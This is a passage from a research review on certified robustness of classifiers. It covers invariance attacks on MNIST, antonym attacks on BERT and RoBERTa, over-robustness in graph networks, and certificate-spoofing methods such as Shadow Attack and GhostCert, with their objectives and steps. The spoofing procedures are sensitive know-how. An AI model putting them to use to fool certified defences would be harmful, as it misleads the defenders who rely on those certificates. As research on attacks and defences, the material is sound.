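Every defended classifier agrees with people less often than the undefended one. The two that best withstand ℓ∞ sensitivity attacks never agree with people after the ℓ∞ invariance attack. However, higher robustness doesn't always come with lower agreement. The ℓ2-trained network has almost no ℓ∞ robustness, yet it agrees with people on only 5 percent of images. These columns are also based on few images. The percentages at ℓ∞ 0.3 are consistent with a set of 21 digits, so 33 percent would be 7 digits and 5 percent would be one.

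Tramèr and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison, using networks that differed only in the ℓ∞ radius used in adversarial training, which ranged from 0 to 0.4. Under sensitivity attacks of size 0.3, the networks trained at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 had accuracies of 0, 6, 92 and 93 percent. Agreement with people on the invariance attacks fell as the training radius rose. Networks trained against ℓ1 changes showed the same trend on the ℓ0 attack (the ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes).

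The decline began at radii below 0.1, far smaller than any change in the test. The existence proof can't explain this, because it applies only when the constant region reaches another true class. Networks hardly resist sensitivity attacks larger than their training radius, and the one trained at 0.3 scored 7 percent against attacks of size 0.4. But the unwanted constancy extends further, since a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on invariance attacks of 0.3 and more. A defender therefore can't rule out the problem merely by choosing a radius smaller than the distance at which the true class changes.

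Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, using a small network and 100 hand-made digits that Tramèr's team had released. Adversarial training at ℓ∞ 0.3 raised the network's accuracy under sensitivity attacks from 0 to 88.9 percent but lowered its agreement with people on the hand-made digits from 80.0 to 57.9 percent.

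The researchers then tried to remove the weakness through training. They generated 500 altered digits with the automated search and had ten people label them. The search also labels each image, but often wrongly, and an ordinary network trained further on those labels fell to 7.9 percent accuracy on unaltered digits. With the people's labels and both kinds of attack in the training data, the network reached 79.0 percent accuracy on sensitivity attacks and 71.0 percent on invariance attacks. This is a compromise, since the ordinary network is still better on invariance attacks and the adversarially trained one is still better on sensitivity attacks. They calculated that the network trained on both kinds of attack is the best of the three if invariance attacks make up 43 to 90 percent of all attacks. The scores varied widely during training. None of the networks had certificates.

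### Text

For text, distance usually means the number of words replaced. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) compared two attacks on the widely used language networks BERT and RoBERTa. The first replaces any number of words with synonyms, which should preserve the true label. The second replaces one word with its antonym, which should change the label. In one example, BERT has to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. Both ask for the difference between analog and digital systems, and BERT correctly calls them duplicates with 92.2 percent confidence. When "difference" is changed to "sameness" in one question, BERT still calls them duplicates, and its confidence rises to 97.6 percent.

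They trained the networks with SAFER, a text counterpart of randomized smoothing that replaces words with random synonyms during training and can certify that a label holds under all such replacements. They also tested their own method, balanced training, which trains the network to represent a sentence close to its synonym versions and far from its antonym versions. In MNLI, the other task in the table, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

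| Task and network | Antonym attack: ordinary / SAFER / balanced | Synonym attack: ordinary / SAFER / balanced |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 57% / 63% / 34% | 37% / 11% / 26% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 56% / 67% / 33% | 31% / 10% / 28% |
| Duplicate questions, BERT | 45% / 50% / 16% | 21% / 5% / 16% |
| Duplicate questions, RoBERTa | 41% / 46% / 13% | 19% / 5% / 17% |

Certified training made the antonym attack more successful in all four cases, by 5 to 11 points, while ordinary accuracy barely changed. Standard adversarial training on synonyms did not have this effect consistently. For BERT on duplicate questions, it lowered the antonym attack's success from 45 to 36 percent. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a "not" instead of swapping in an antonym, they found the trade-off on the duplicate-question task but no significant one on MNLI.

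Unlike the certificates in the MNIST result, SAFER's are meant to cover synonyms, so they don't require the network to ignore an antonym. The higher success rate looks like a side effect of training, similar to the decline in Tramèr and colleagues' networks with small training radii. The certificates may still cover some antonyms, because the researchers picked synonyms by how close words lie in a table of word vectors, and words with opposite meanings often lie close together. The researchers did not compute certificates, and they assumed, without asking people, that an antonym changes the true label. That assumption sometimes fails. For example, changing "great" to "bad" in a remark about the weather need not affect whether another sentence follows from it. The absolute success rates are therefore unreliable, but the differences between training methods are less affected because every method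 faced the same kind of attack.

Uncertified language models also miss small changes in meaning. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six language models on writing Python programs from short task descriptions. When an edit reversed a key word, such as changing "max" to "min", the models adapted their programs in only 54 percent of cases. They did better after the researchers removed cues that tied the description to the original task. Nobody had trained these models to ignore the edits, so some of this constancy does not come from certified training.

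### Graphs

A graph here is a network of linked items, or nodes, such as papers that cite each other. The classifier labels each node using that node's features and those of its neighbours, and the attacker adds or removes links. People can't judge by eye whether a node still belongs to its class after an attack. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) therefore generated graphs from a random process they had defined, which let them calculate the most probable class of any node before and after an attack. They used this calculation as the oracle.

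Their graphs had 1,000 nodes in two classes. A typical node had about four links, three of them to its own class. The researchers repeatedly added a new node and attached extra links from it to nodes of the other class. In one setting, the features alone identified the class 68 percent of the time, and the features and links together identified it 92 percent of the time. One extra link in that setting changed the true class of 9 percent of the nodes, two changed 26 percent, three 47 percent and four 67 percent. Adding two more links than the node originally had changed 99 percent. When the features alone nearly determined the class, that last attack changed only 9 percent.

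A certificate against three link changes would therefore be harmful in the first setting, because a classifier that kept its label on all of these nodes after three added links would be wrong on 47 percent of them. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness, and they measured how much of the apparent robustness of ordinary graph networks it accounts for. For one standard design, with somewhat less informative features, the share was 30.3 percent under a weak attack and 11.4 percent under a strong one. Feeding the known labels of neighbouring nodes into the prediction reduced the share under the weak attack to 20.9 percent without loss of accuracy.

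Real graphs have no such oracle. On Cora-ML, a network of research papers, half of the nodes with a single link kept their label through more than ten link changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness in the most resistant quarter of nodes but can't confirm it.

Certificates for graphs have since grown much larger. *AGNNCert* (2025) describes a method that divides a graph into parts, classifies with each part and takes a vote, so a changed link can affect only a limited number of votes. On node classification, it tolerates up to 200 arbitrary link changes, and the attacker may place all of them on one node. In the synthetic graphs, far fewer changes would alter that node's true class wherever links matter. The real datasets could behave differently, since a paper's subject doesn't depend only on who cites it. Still, a certificate of 200 link changes is hard to justify for a node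 with four links unless the node's features determine its class.

### Current radii and the distances between classes

Whether today's image classifiers are vulnerable to the same attack depends on how their certified radii compare with how much an image must change before people see a different class.

An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is still common for CIFAR-10. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses it for a network trained with CROWN-IBP, the method behind the certified MNIST model. The paper also smooths a second network with σ = 0.25 and tests it at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, that network can certify a radius of at most about 0.8. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) reports mean ℓ2 radii between 0.46 and 1.18 for three smoothed networks of a newer type. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports median radii of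 about 0.2 or 0.5, depending on the calculation method, for 2,021 newer images of the same kind.

In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people saw another class in roughly 280 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images after ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Such a change has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.7 across a whole image, and the smoothed networks mostly stay below that, though not by much. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people, and they note that some defences have aimed to withstand changes of 32/255.

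| Task | Certified radius | Change that gives a new true class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.4 for 87% of test digits | 0.4 for 88% of hand-altered digits |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 as the usual test radius | 8/255 for about 3% of images; 25/255 reliably |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | averages of about 0.2 to 1.2 | at most 1.7 for the same 3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1.0 for 37% of photographs and 3.0 for 12% in 2019 | 19 and 22 in two object swaps; 30 for most guided changes |
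| Graph nodes, links changed | up to 200 | about as many as the node has, in synthetic graphs |

On CIFAR-10 the two ranges barely overlap. A classifier could leave those 280 images uncertified and reach a certified accuracy of 97 percent at 8/255 without being forced into an error. Real scores are much lower. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network scored 73.7 percent under attack, and its certified accuracy can't be higher than that. Their results also show that the benchmark understates robustness in some cases. When they removed all 727 images that no longer fitted their label, the network's score rose to 79.5 percent and their estimate for people rose from 90.5 to 96.5 percent. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) makes the same point in theory: the standard robust error is only an upper bound on a classifier's weakness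 to attacks that preserve the true label.

On ImageNet the gap remains wide. Gaziv and colleagues also found that changes had to be about twice as large for people to switch category as often as a comparable adversarially trained network, so the network still changes its label too early. However, the distances in the table are only upper bounds, because a better guide than the networks of 2023 might find smaller changes that reach another class.

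Robustness to small changes doesn't make a network categorize images as people do, either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reaches this conclusion using four ImageNet networks trained at ℓ∞ 4/255 and 17 other robust networks. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) leaves open whether such robustness helps against large changes to photographs that don't change a network's label. On MNIST, robustness to small changes made this problem worse. Nobody can run the equivalent test on certified ImageNet classifiers until their certified radii are several times larger.

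## Why do classifiers learn labels that are constant across a change of class?

The certified MNIST model that gave redrawn digits their old labels classifies ordinary digits accurately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) that CROWN-IBP networks trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 mislabel about 1 percent of clean test digits, while those trained at 0.4 mislabel 1.8 to 2.8 percent. Doubling the radius, to a size at which people often see a new digit, raised the error rate on clean digits by only about one or two percentage points.

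It is puzzling that classifiers learn to keep the same label when the true class changes, because a network that ignores meaningful changes should do worse on new data. Tramèr and colleagues ask how such a classifier can fit its training data and why it still labels unseen data correctly.

### What the training data must leave out

A classifier that is constant within the training radius of each training item can fit its training data only if items of different classes are more than twice that radius apart. Otherwise, the balls around two such items would meet, and the classifier would have to give both items the same label.

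Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the closest two MNIST training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so a classifier can fit the training set perfectly up to a radius of about 0.37. At a radius of 0.4, the regions around those two digits overlap, but such overlaps must be rare, since no test digit is within 0.8 of a training digit of another class. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between classes is 0.212, which allows a radius of 27/255. That is slightly more than the 25/255 at which altered CIFAR-10 images reliably fooled people.

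Yang and colleagues prove that if these gaps between classes are all at least 2r, some classifier labels every item correctly and is constant within r of it. Their classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. They infer that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict, which is true under the constant definition of robustness. But in the earlier example on a line, the nearest-class rule gives the wrong threshold, 0.3, because the distances between clean items don't determine where the true class changes.

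The data can leave this open only if they lack inputs that people could label. Yang and colleagues call the standard image collections "quite clean" and note that they contain few dogs that look like cats. MNIST's digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even infinitely many such digits might never include one of their altered images.

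When inputs have many dimensions, clean data also fill very little of the space that a robust classifier labels. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, scale all inputs to an ℓ2 length of at most 1. They prove that if a classifier has a low error rate under changes of size ε, then nearly all the data from at least one class lie in a small part of the input space. The volume of this part is at most e^(−nε) times the volume of the region that gets that class's label, where n is the number of input dimensions. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 10^(−34) of the region. Held-out items come from the same small part, so testing on them gives almost no evidence about the rest of the region.

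### A model with an overly robust feature

To explain why the labels are right on new data, Tramèr and colleagues constructed a simple two-class problem. Each item starts from a hidden value z, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and has these features:

- x1 = z/2;
- x2 = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise;
- many further features, each of which follows z only very weakly.

The true label is defined as the sign of x1. Since x1 is always 0.5 or −0.5, no ℓ∞ change below 0.5 can alter the true label, but any larger change can.

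The number k controls how informative x2 is about z. With k = 100, x2 agrees with z only 50.5 percent of the time, barely better than chance. But people who assemble a dataset usually discard odd items, which can turn an accidental clue into a reliable one. In the model, this cleaning lowers k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.1, x2 agrees with z 95.5 percent of the time.

We can compare a classifier that uses only x1 with one that uses only x2. Since x2 is always 1 or −1, changing it by up to 0.99 cannot flip its sign.

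| | Uses x1 | Uses x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cleaned data | 100% | 95.5% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.4 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.99 | 0% | 95.5% |
| Agreement with the true label after the worst change of up to 0.99 | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy on uncleaned data, k = 100 | 100% | 50.5% |

At any test radius between 0.5 and 0.99, the benchmark prefers the classifier that uses the wrong feature. An attacker can defeat that classifier by lowering x1 from 0.5 to −0.1, which changes the true label and leaves x2 alone. (Tramèr and colleagues also let a small share δ of the training labels be wrong. With δ = 1 percent, the 95.5 becomes 94.5.)

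Certifying received inputs doesn't help here. In the example on the line, the altered input lay close to the classifier's threshold and had a small certified radius. But in this model the alteration leaves x2 unchanged, so the altered input has the same radius of 1 as the clean one. A defender who requires a radius of 0.99 would accept it with the wrong label.

Tramèr and colleagues use the many weak features to explain sensitivity attacks in the same model. They argue that cleaning makes these features useful in combination, so an ordinary classifier relies on them and an attacker can shift them all slightly. This half of the argument has a gap, because in the problem as they define it, x1 determines the true label and the labelling mistakes are random, so the best possible classifier would ignore every other feature. The argument holds only if x1 is noisy or hard to learn, and they mention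 the latter as an alternative.

### Pixel counts and thresholds in MNIST

Their real example of such a feature is the number of pixels in a digit that are brighter than one half. A thin 8 can have fewer bright pixels than a thick 1, so this count is presumably a poor clue to digits in general, but in MNIST it is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. It is also robust to ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, for the same reason as the classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white.

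Tramèr and colleagues mention this only in a footnote and give no accuracy for it, and a pixel count alone could never identify ten digits. But a network can combine many features that depend only on which pixels pass a threshold. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes two MNIST networks that learned to do this during adversarial training. Their first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three multiplied a pixel by a constant, subtracted another constant and replaced negative results with zero, so faint strokes disappeared. When the researchers built these properties in by hand, without adversarial training, a simple attack defeated the networks on every test image.

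These networks have no certificates, but the certified model's high certified accuracy at 0.4 shows that it too relies on something like x2.

### How training objectives favour these features

Training adjusts a network to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training items. The CROWN-IBP loss combines the ordinary loss on the clean item with a second part, which uses the worst scores that the bounds allow anywhere in the ball and always counts the clean item's label as the right answer. The weight on this second part rises during training from 0 to either 0.5 or 1 in the two best-performing schedules. Neither part contains information about where the true label changes. In the two-class model, a training radius of 0.6 would penalise the x1 classifier on every item and the x2 classifier on fewer than 5 percent.

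For randomized smoothing, *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) includes the certified radius in the loss. For each correctly labeled item, it adds a penalty proportional to the amount by which the radius falls short of a target. With a target of 1, the x1 classifier would be penalized for a shortfall of 0.5 on every item. The x2 classifier would incur no radius penalty, only the ordinary loss on its few errors.

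Researchers then often compared the results by average certified radius, which counts mislabelled items as zero. On this measure the x2 classifier scores 0.95 and the x1 classifier 0.5. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that even a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any average radius if the defender draws enough noisy copies. They also show that the measure mostly rewards progress on easy items. For example, raising the winning label's vote share from 99 to 99.9 percent adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 76 percent.

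Training methods also favor easy images. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly easy and hard CIFAR-10 images affect a network's parameters during training. Easy images had 0.45 times the effect of hard ones with plain noise training, but 4.28 times the effect with the method that had the highest average radius of the five compared. The researchers then discarded hard images, gave easy ones more weight and set a new record for average radius on CIFAR-10. They did not study invariance attacks, but some hard images probably lie near a class boundary, and a network that learns little from them loses information about where the class changes.

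None of this explains why agreement with people on MNIST began to fall at training radii below 0.1. In the two-class model, the x1 classifier is the best choice at any radius below 0.5. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) proves a similar general result: if the true label is constant in every ball, robust and ordinary training lead to the same classifier given unlimited data. Real training sets are finite, so robust training could still do harm at small radii.

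The form of the loss may also contribute. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) points out that the usual robust loss trains a network to keep each class's probability constant throughout the ball, not just the label. The paper calls this an "overcorrection towards smoothness". A network trained to stay equally confident up to the edge of the ball probably won't change its label until well beyond it.

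Ordinary training can cause the problem too. Jacobsen and colleagues trace part of the excessive constancy in undefended networks to the standard loss, which does not push a network to use every feature relevant to the class. Once the network has found enough features to separate the training items, the loss does little to make it learn more.

### Training on shifted and rotated digits

In the two-class model, a designer who knows that x2 is irrelevant can fix this by randomising x2 in the training data, so that only x1 remains useful. This is an example of data augmentation, which means changing training items in ways that should not affect their label.

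Tramèr and colleagues augmented the MNIST training data with small rotations and shifts. For each training digit, they drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift, ran an ℓ∞ attack on each transformed image and trained on the most damaging result. They used attack sizes from 0 to 0.4. This augmentation should make robustness at large radii harder to achieve, because their search for invariance attacks also starts by shifting and rotating digits of other classes until they lie close to the target. Augmentation adds some of these nearby digits, which the original training data lacked, so a network trained at a large radius has to meet contradictory requirements.

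Training at large radii did become harder. At 0.25 and above, it worked only if the researchers started at 0.2 and raised the attack size in steps. The augmented networks also agreed with people more often on the digits changed by the ℓ∞ attack of size 0.4, but those trained at large radii still agreed less often than an undefended network did.

One likely reason is that rotating or shifting a digit hardly changes how many bright pixels it has, so the pixel count remains as useful a clue as before. Randomising the count would require varying the stroke thickness. Augmentation removes only the clues that a designer thinks of. Training directly on labelled invariance attacks, as Rauter and colleagues did, avoids this guesswork. They found that the network should train on invariance and sensitivity attacks at the same time rather than one after the other.

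### Do photographs have such features?

On photographs, training at large radii reduces accuracy. The CROWN-IBP networks mislabelled 26 to 29 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images when trained for a radius of 2/255, 45 to 55 percent for 8/255, and 57 to 67 percent for 16/255. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect for four kinds of adversarial training. Doubling the attack size from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy in all four, with the largest drop from 81.1 to 64.9 percent and the smallest from 80.5 to 75.3 percent.

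Addepalli and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. At 16/255 an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, but the training label is still "frog". They changed the objective so that, for some of the larger changes, the network is trained to match a blend of its predictions on the clean image and on an even more strongly altered image, instead of the clean prediction alone. This gave better results than earlier methods at both 16/255 and 8/255.

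CIFAR-10's training images are far enough apart for a perfect fit at 16/255, so the conflict they describe is not a strict contradiction. The conflict does suggest that CIFAR-10 has few features that both predict the class and survive such large changes. Yang and colleagues, who studied smaller radii, offer another explanation. They found that robust networks do much better on their training images than on new ones, and that dropout, a standard remedy for this, narrows the gap. Both the shortage of features and the poor generalization could contribute.

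There is some evidence that robust training also makes networks rely more on accidental clues in photographs. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) analysed a linear model with "core" features, which determine the answer, and "spurious" ones, which are only correlated with it. Training against ℓ2 attacks increased the model's reliance on spurious features, because using more features forces an attacker to spread a limited budget over them. With ℓ∞ attacks, this happened only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones, just as x2 has twice the scale of x1.

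They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks by placing objects on backgrounds from other classes. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. One ℓ2 network lost 18.9 percent of its accuracy, compared with 9.7 percent for its ordinary counterpart. However, these networks had no certificates, and replacing a background is a far larger change than any certificate for photographs covers.

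We can't tell from the two-class model how common such features are in photographs. An attacker can change its x1 and x2 independently, whereas an object and its accidental clues often share the same pixels. The model also assumes that the true label always changes at exactly 0.5 and that cleaning improves x2 by a chosen amount. It proves that an overly robust classifier can exist and score well, but not that training will find one. On MNIST, training did produce such a classifier, the certified model. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues name no feature that corresponds to x2, and the best CROWN-IBP network at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of only 23 percent.

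## Can an attacker get a certificate for a wrong label?

An attacker can get a certificate for a wrong label because any input deep inside the region that the classifier assigns to one class gets a certificate, whether or not that class is correct. In certificate spoofing, the attacker changes a correctly labeled input so that it lies far enough inside a wrong class's region to get a certificate there. The attacker chooses a change that people overlook, so the input's true label stays the same.

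Spoofing reverses the invariance attack that exposed the certified MNIST model:

| | Invariance attack | Certificate spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| True label | changes | stays the same |
| Classifier's label | stays the same | becomes wrong |
| Size of the change | can be within the clean input's certified radius | always beyond it |
| Certificate that misleads | the one on the clean input | the one on the received input |

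A spoofing change has a minimum size. Suppose the clean input x has a certified radius R, and the altered input x + δ has a different label with a certified radius r. The two balls cannot share a point, since that point would have two labels. Therefore

‖δ‖ ≥ R + r.

In the earlier example on a line, the classifier with its threshold at 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.6 around the class B item at 0.9. If an attacker moves this item by 0.8, to 0.1, the classifier labels it A and certifies a radius of 0.2, although the true class is still B. A smaller change could not produce the label A with a certified radius of 0.2.

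Both certificates in the example are true. The first covers changes of up to 0.6, and the attacker made a larger one. The second guarantees only that the label is A everywhere within 0.2 of the received input. In other attacks, the attacker tries to make a certificate false. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) discusses one that exploits rounding errors in computer arithmetic to find a label change inside the certified radius. The researchers could not reproduce that attack, but they propose a form of smoothing with sound arithmetic that rules it out but does not prevent spoofing.

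Attackers can use certification software themselves. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) starts from ordinary adversarial examples, fits a box around them in the space of images, and shrinks the box until a standard verification program proves that every image inside gets the same wrong label. On a CIFAR-10 network, this took about two minutes, and some boxes contained around 10^573 mislabelled images.

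### Shadow Attack

To spoof a certificate for a photograph, an attacker needs a change that is large in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance yet easy to miss. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, use smooth, nearly colourless changes in brightness, and they call the method Shadow Attack. For each wrong label y', the attack searches for the change δ that minimises

L(x + δ, y') + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂T(δ) + λ₃D(δ),

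and it keeps the best result over all the wrong labels it tries. The λs are fixed weights, and the four terms are:

- L, the loss for the wrong label, averaged over many noisy copies of the altered image. It is low when the base classifier confidently gives y' to most copies. Lowering it tends to raise the certified radius of the wrong label.
- C, the colour shift. It averages the size of the change in the red, green and blue channels separately, squares the three averages and adds them.
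- T, the roughness, which adds up differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels.
- D, the difference between the changes to the three colour channels. A simpler version of the attack applies the same change to all three, so D is zero and each pixel only gets lighter or darker.

None of these penalties caps the ℓ2 distance. If an attacker darkens a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph by 5 percent of the brightness range, the ℓ2 change is about 19, many times larger than typical certified radii for photographs. But T and D are both zero, and C is only 0.0075.

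#### Results against randomized smoothing

Ghiasi and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers using 400 noisy copies per image and 300 search steps, although ten steps were enough on CIFAR-10. On images where the classifier had not abstained, the full attack always found an adversarial example, and the version with equal colour channels succeeded on 98.5 percent. The table gives the average certified radii of the clean and attacked images.

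| Dataset | Noise σ | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the spoofed radii are larger on average than the natural ones. On ImageNet, the two are almost equal at σ = 0.25, and the spoofed radii are clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels. Ghiasi and colleagues nevertheless write that the spoofed radii are larger on average, without excepting any dataset or noise level. One reason for the weaker ImageNet results may be that, to save computing time, the researchers tried only ten preselected labels out of 999 wrong ones, whereas they tried all nine wrong labels for each CIFAR-10 image. A wider search might have found larger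 radii.

The difference matters to a defender who wants to catch spoofed images by requiring a large radius. If the radii follow bell curves with the reported averages and spreads, then at σ = 0.5, requiring a radius of 0.5 would reject about 55 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 14 percent of attacked ones, which is worse than having no rule. On ImageNet, it would reject about 31 percent of clean images and 74 percent of attacked ones, so it would help somewhat, at least against this attack.

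Adversarial training did not prevent the attack on CIFAR-10. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a smoothed classifier with an adversarially trained base network. At σ = 0.5, its average certified radius on clean images was 0.60, up from 0.47 without adversarial training, but attacked images still had a larger average radius of 0.65.

#### Results against CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP certifies ℓ∞ changes without noisy copies, so the researchers replaced the loss L with the part of the CROWN-IBP training loss that rewards tight bounds, computed for the wrong label. An image and its attacked version can both have certificates at 8/255 for different labels only if the attack changes at least one pixel value by more than 16/255, or about 6 percent of the brightness range. A brightness change that large can look natural in a photograph.

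Ghiasi and colleagues report failure rates for the networks and for the attack. Subtracting these rates from 100 gives the shares in the next table, which are averages over nine small and eight large CIFAR-10 networks at each radius.

| Networks and radius | Clean images with a certified correct label | Attacked images with a certified wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 2/255 | 42% | 46% |
| Large, 2/255 | 46% | 50% |
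| Small, 8/255 | 28% | 33% |
| Large, 8/255 | 29% | 33% |

In all four groups, the attack obtained certified wrong labels more often than the networks certified correct labels on clean images. For the 2/255 networks, the paper's text gives a certification rate of "roughly 15%" for attacked images, but its table implies about half. CROWN-IBP networks trained for 8/255 mislabel about half of all clean CIFAR-10 images. If the test included those images, the attack only had to get their existing wrong labels certified.

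### GhostCert

The changes that Shadow Attack makes are large enough that people might notice them. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, looked for smaller ones. Their attack, GhostCert, sets a hard limit on the ℓ2 size of the change and confines it to the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier. It has four steps:

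1. Compute a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the classifier's decision.
2. Divide the image into regions with Segment Anything, a program that finds the outlines of objects. Discard regions of 300 pixels or fewer.
3. Score each region by how much it overlaps with the salient area, and keep the best five as a mask.
4. Add noise to many copies of the image and repeatedly adjust the change inside the mask to raise the loss for the correct label. After each adjustment, rescale the change to the ℓ2 budget and erase whatever lies outside the mask.

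The outlines help hide the change because its edges coincide with edges already in the picture. The last step describes an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a label in advance and lowers the loss for that label instead. Both attacks require the network's parameters and the defender's noise level. GhostCert does not use the reported radius to guide its search, but an attacker can use radii to shrink a change, as Cullen, Liu and colleagues do in *Et Tu Certifications*.

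Vo and colleagues tested GhostCert with ℓ2 budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. A change of size 4, spread evenly over a quarter of a 224 by 224 photograph, alters each color value in that area by only about 5 on the 255-step brightness scale. In one of their examples, the clean image has a certified radius of 0.40. Shadow Attack obtained a certified radius of 1.14 for a wrong label with a change of size 13.28, while GhostCert obtained 1.23 with a change of size 4.

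The radius of 1.23 is probably the largest that the certification procedure could return. The researchers used 1,000 noisy copies and a 0.1 percent error rate, which limit the radius to 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If they used that noise level here, the classifier gave all 1,000 copies the wrong label. By the inequality above, an attacker needs a change of at least 1.63 to get this radius from this image, so GhostCert's change of 4 is less than three times the minimum.

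#### Success rates and radii

The experiments covered three certified defences on ImageNet, each with 100 images that the defence had correctly labelled and certified. The simplest was one standard network with randomized smoothing. Another averaged the scores of three networks before voting. The third, DensePure, uses an image generator to remove the noise from each noisy copy of an image before a large network classifies it.

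Against the three-network defence at σ = 0.25, GhostCert's untargeted attack succeeded on nearly all images, while Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40 percent. Against DensePure, GhostCert succeeded on 30 to 100 percent of images, compared with 30 to 65 percent for the Shadow variants. Targeted attacks, which must reach a chosen label, were harder. Against the three-network defence at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on more than 80 percent of images and Shadow Attack on just over 20 percent. Both did worse at higher noise levels.

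GhostCert's untargeted attacks produced spoofed radii that approached or exceeded those of the original images against the single network and, at σ = 0.5, against the three-network defence. At σ = 1.0, every attack's radii against the three-network defence were smaller than those of the original images. Against DensePure, GhostCert succeeded more often than Shadow Attack, but its radii were similar or slightly smaller. Vo and colleagues still consider DensePure the most effective of the three defences.

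The untargeted success rates overstate how often the attack spoofed a certificate. The main text defines success as the share of images that the classifier mislabels, but the appendix's formula counts every image that the defence no longer certifies as its original class. That includes images on which the defence abstained and so certified no wrong label. The targeted rates don't have this problem, because they count only images certified as the class the attacker chose.

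The untargeted and targeted success rates can differ widely. In a small test on 20 images against the three-network defence at σ = 0.5, the untargeted rate was 90 percent and the targeted rate 30 percent with a budget of 10. With a budget of 2, the rates were 35 percent and zero. The gap is partly because reaching one particular label is harder than reaching any wrong label, but abstentions may also account for some of it.

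#### How often the defence abstained

Vo and colleagues report abstentions only for targeted attacks. The table shows the share of attacked images for which the single smoothed network returned no label.

| Attack and ℓ2 budget | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostCert, 2 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| GhostCert, 4 | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| GhostCert, 6 | 16% | 52% | 21% |
| GhostCert, 8 | 4% | 38% | 34% |
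| GhostCert, 10 | 2% | 45% | 45% |
| Shadow Attack, no budget | 25% | 27% | 34% |

An image moved from one class's region to another passes through a zone where no label has a clear majority and the defence abstains. At σ = 0.25, most images apparently get through this zone even with a small attack budget. At σ = 0.5, most seem to remain inside it with a budget of 2. At the highest noise level, images may not reach the zone with small budgets, which would explain why abstentions rise with the budget. An attacker might cause abstentions on purpose, but they count as failures when the goal is spoofing a certificate.

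#### Whether people notice

In a user study, people saw pairs of attacked images, one from GhostCert and one from Shadow Attack, and chose the more natural image. They chose GhostCert's image 74 percent of the time when its budget was 2, and 69, 58, 60 and 62 percent of the time when its budget was 4, 6, 8 and 10. The results show that GhostCert's changes look more natural than Shadow Attack's, but participants didn't compare either image with the original, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice the changes.

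No one asked the participants what the images depicted, either, although spoofing requires the true label to stay the same. It probably does stay the same at these budgets, because in the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, changes guided by the best network began to affect which category people saw only at an ℓ2 distance of about 9.

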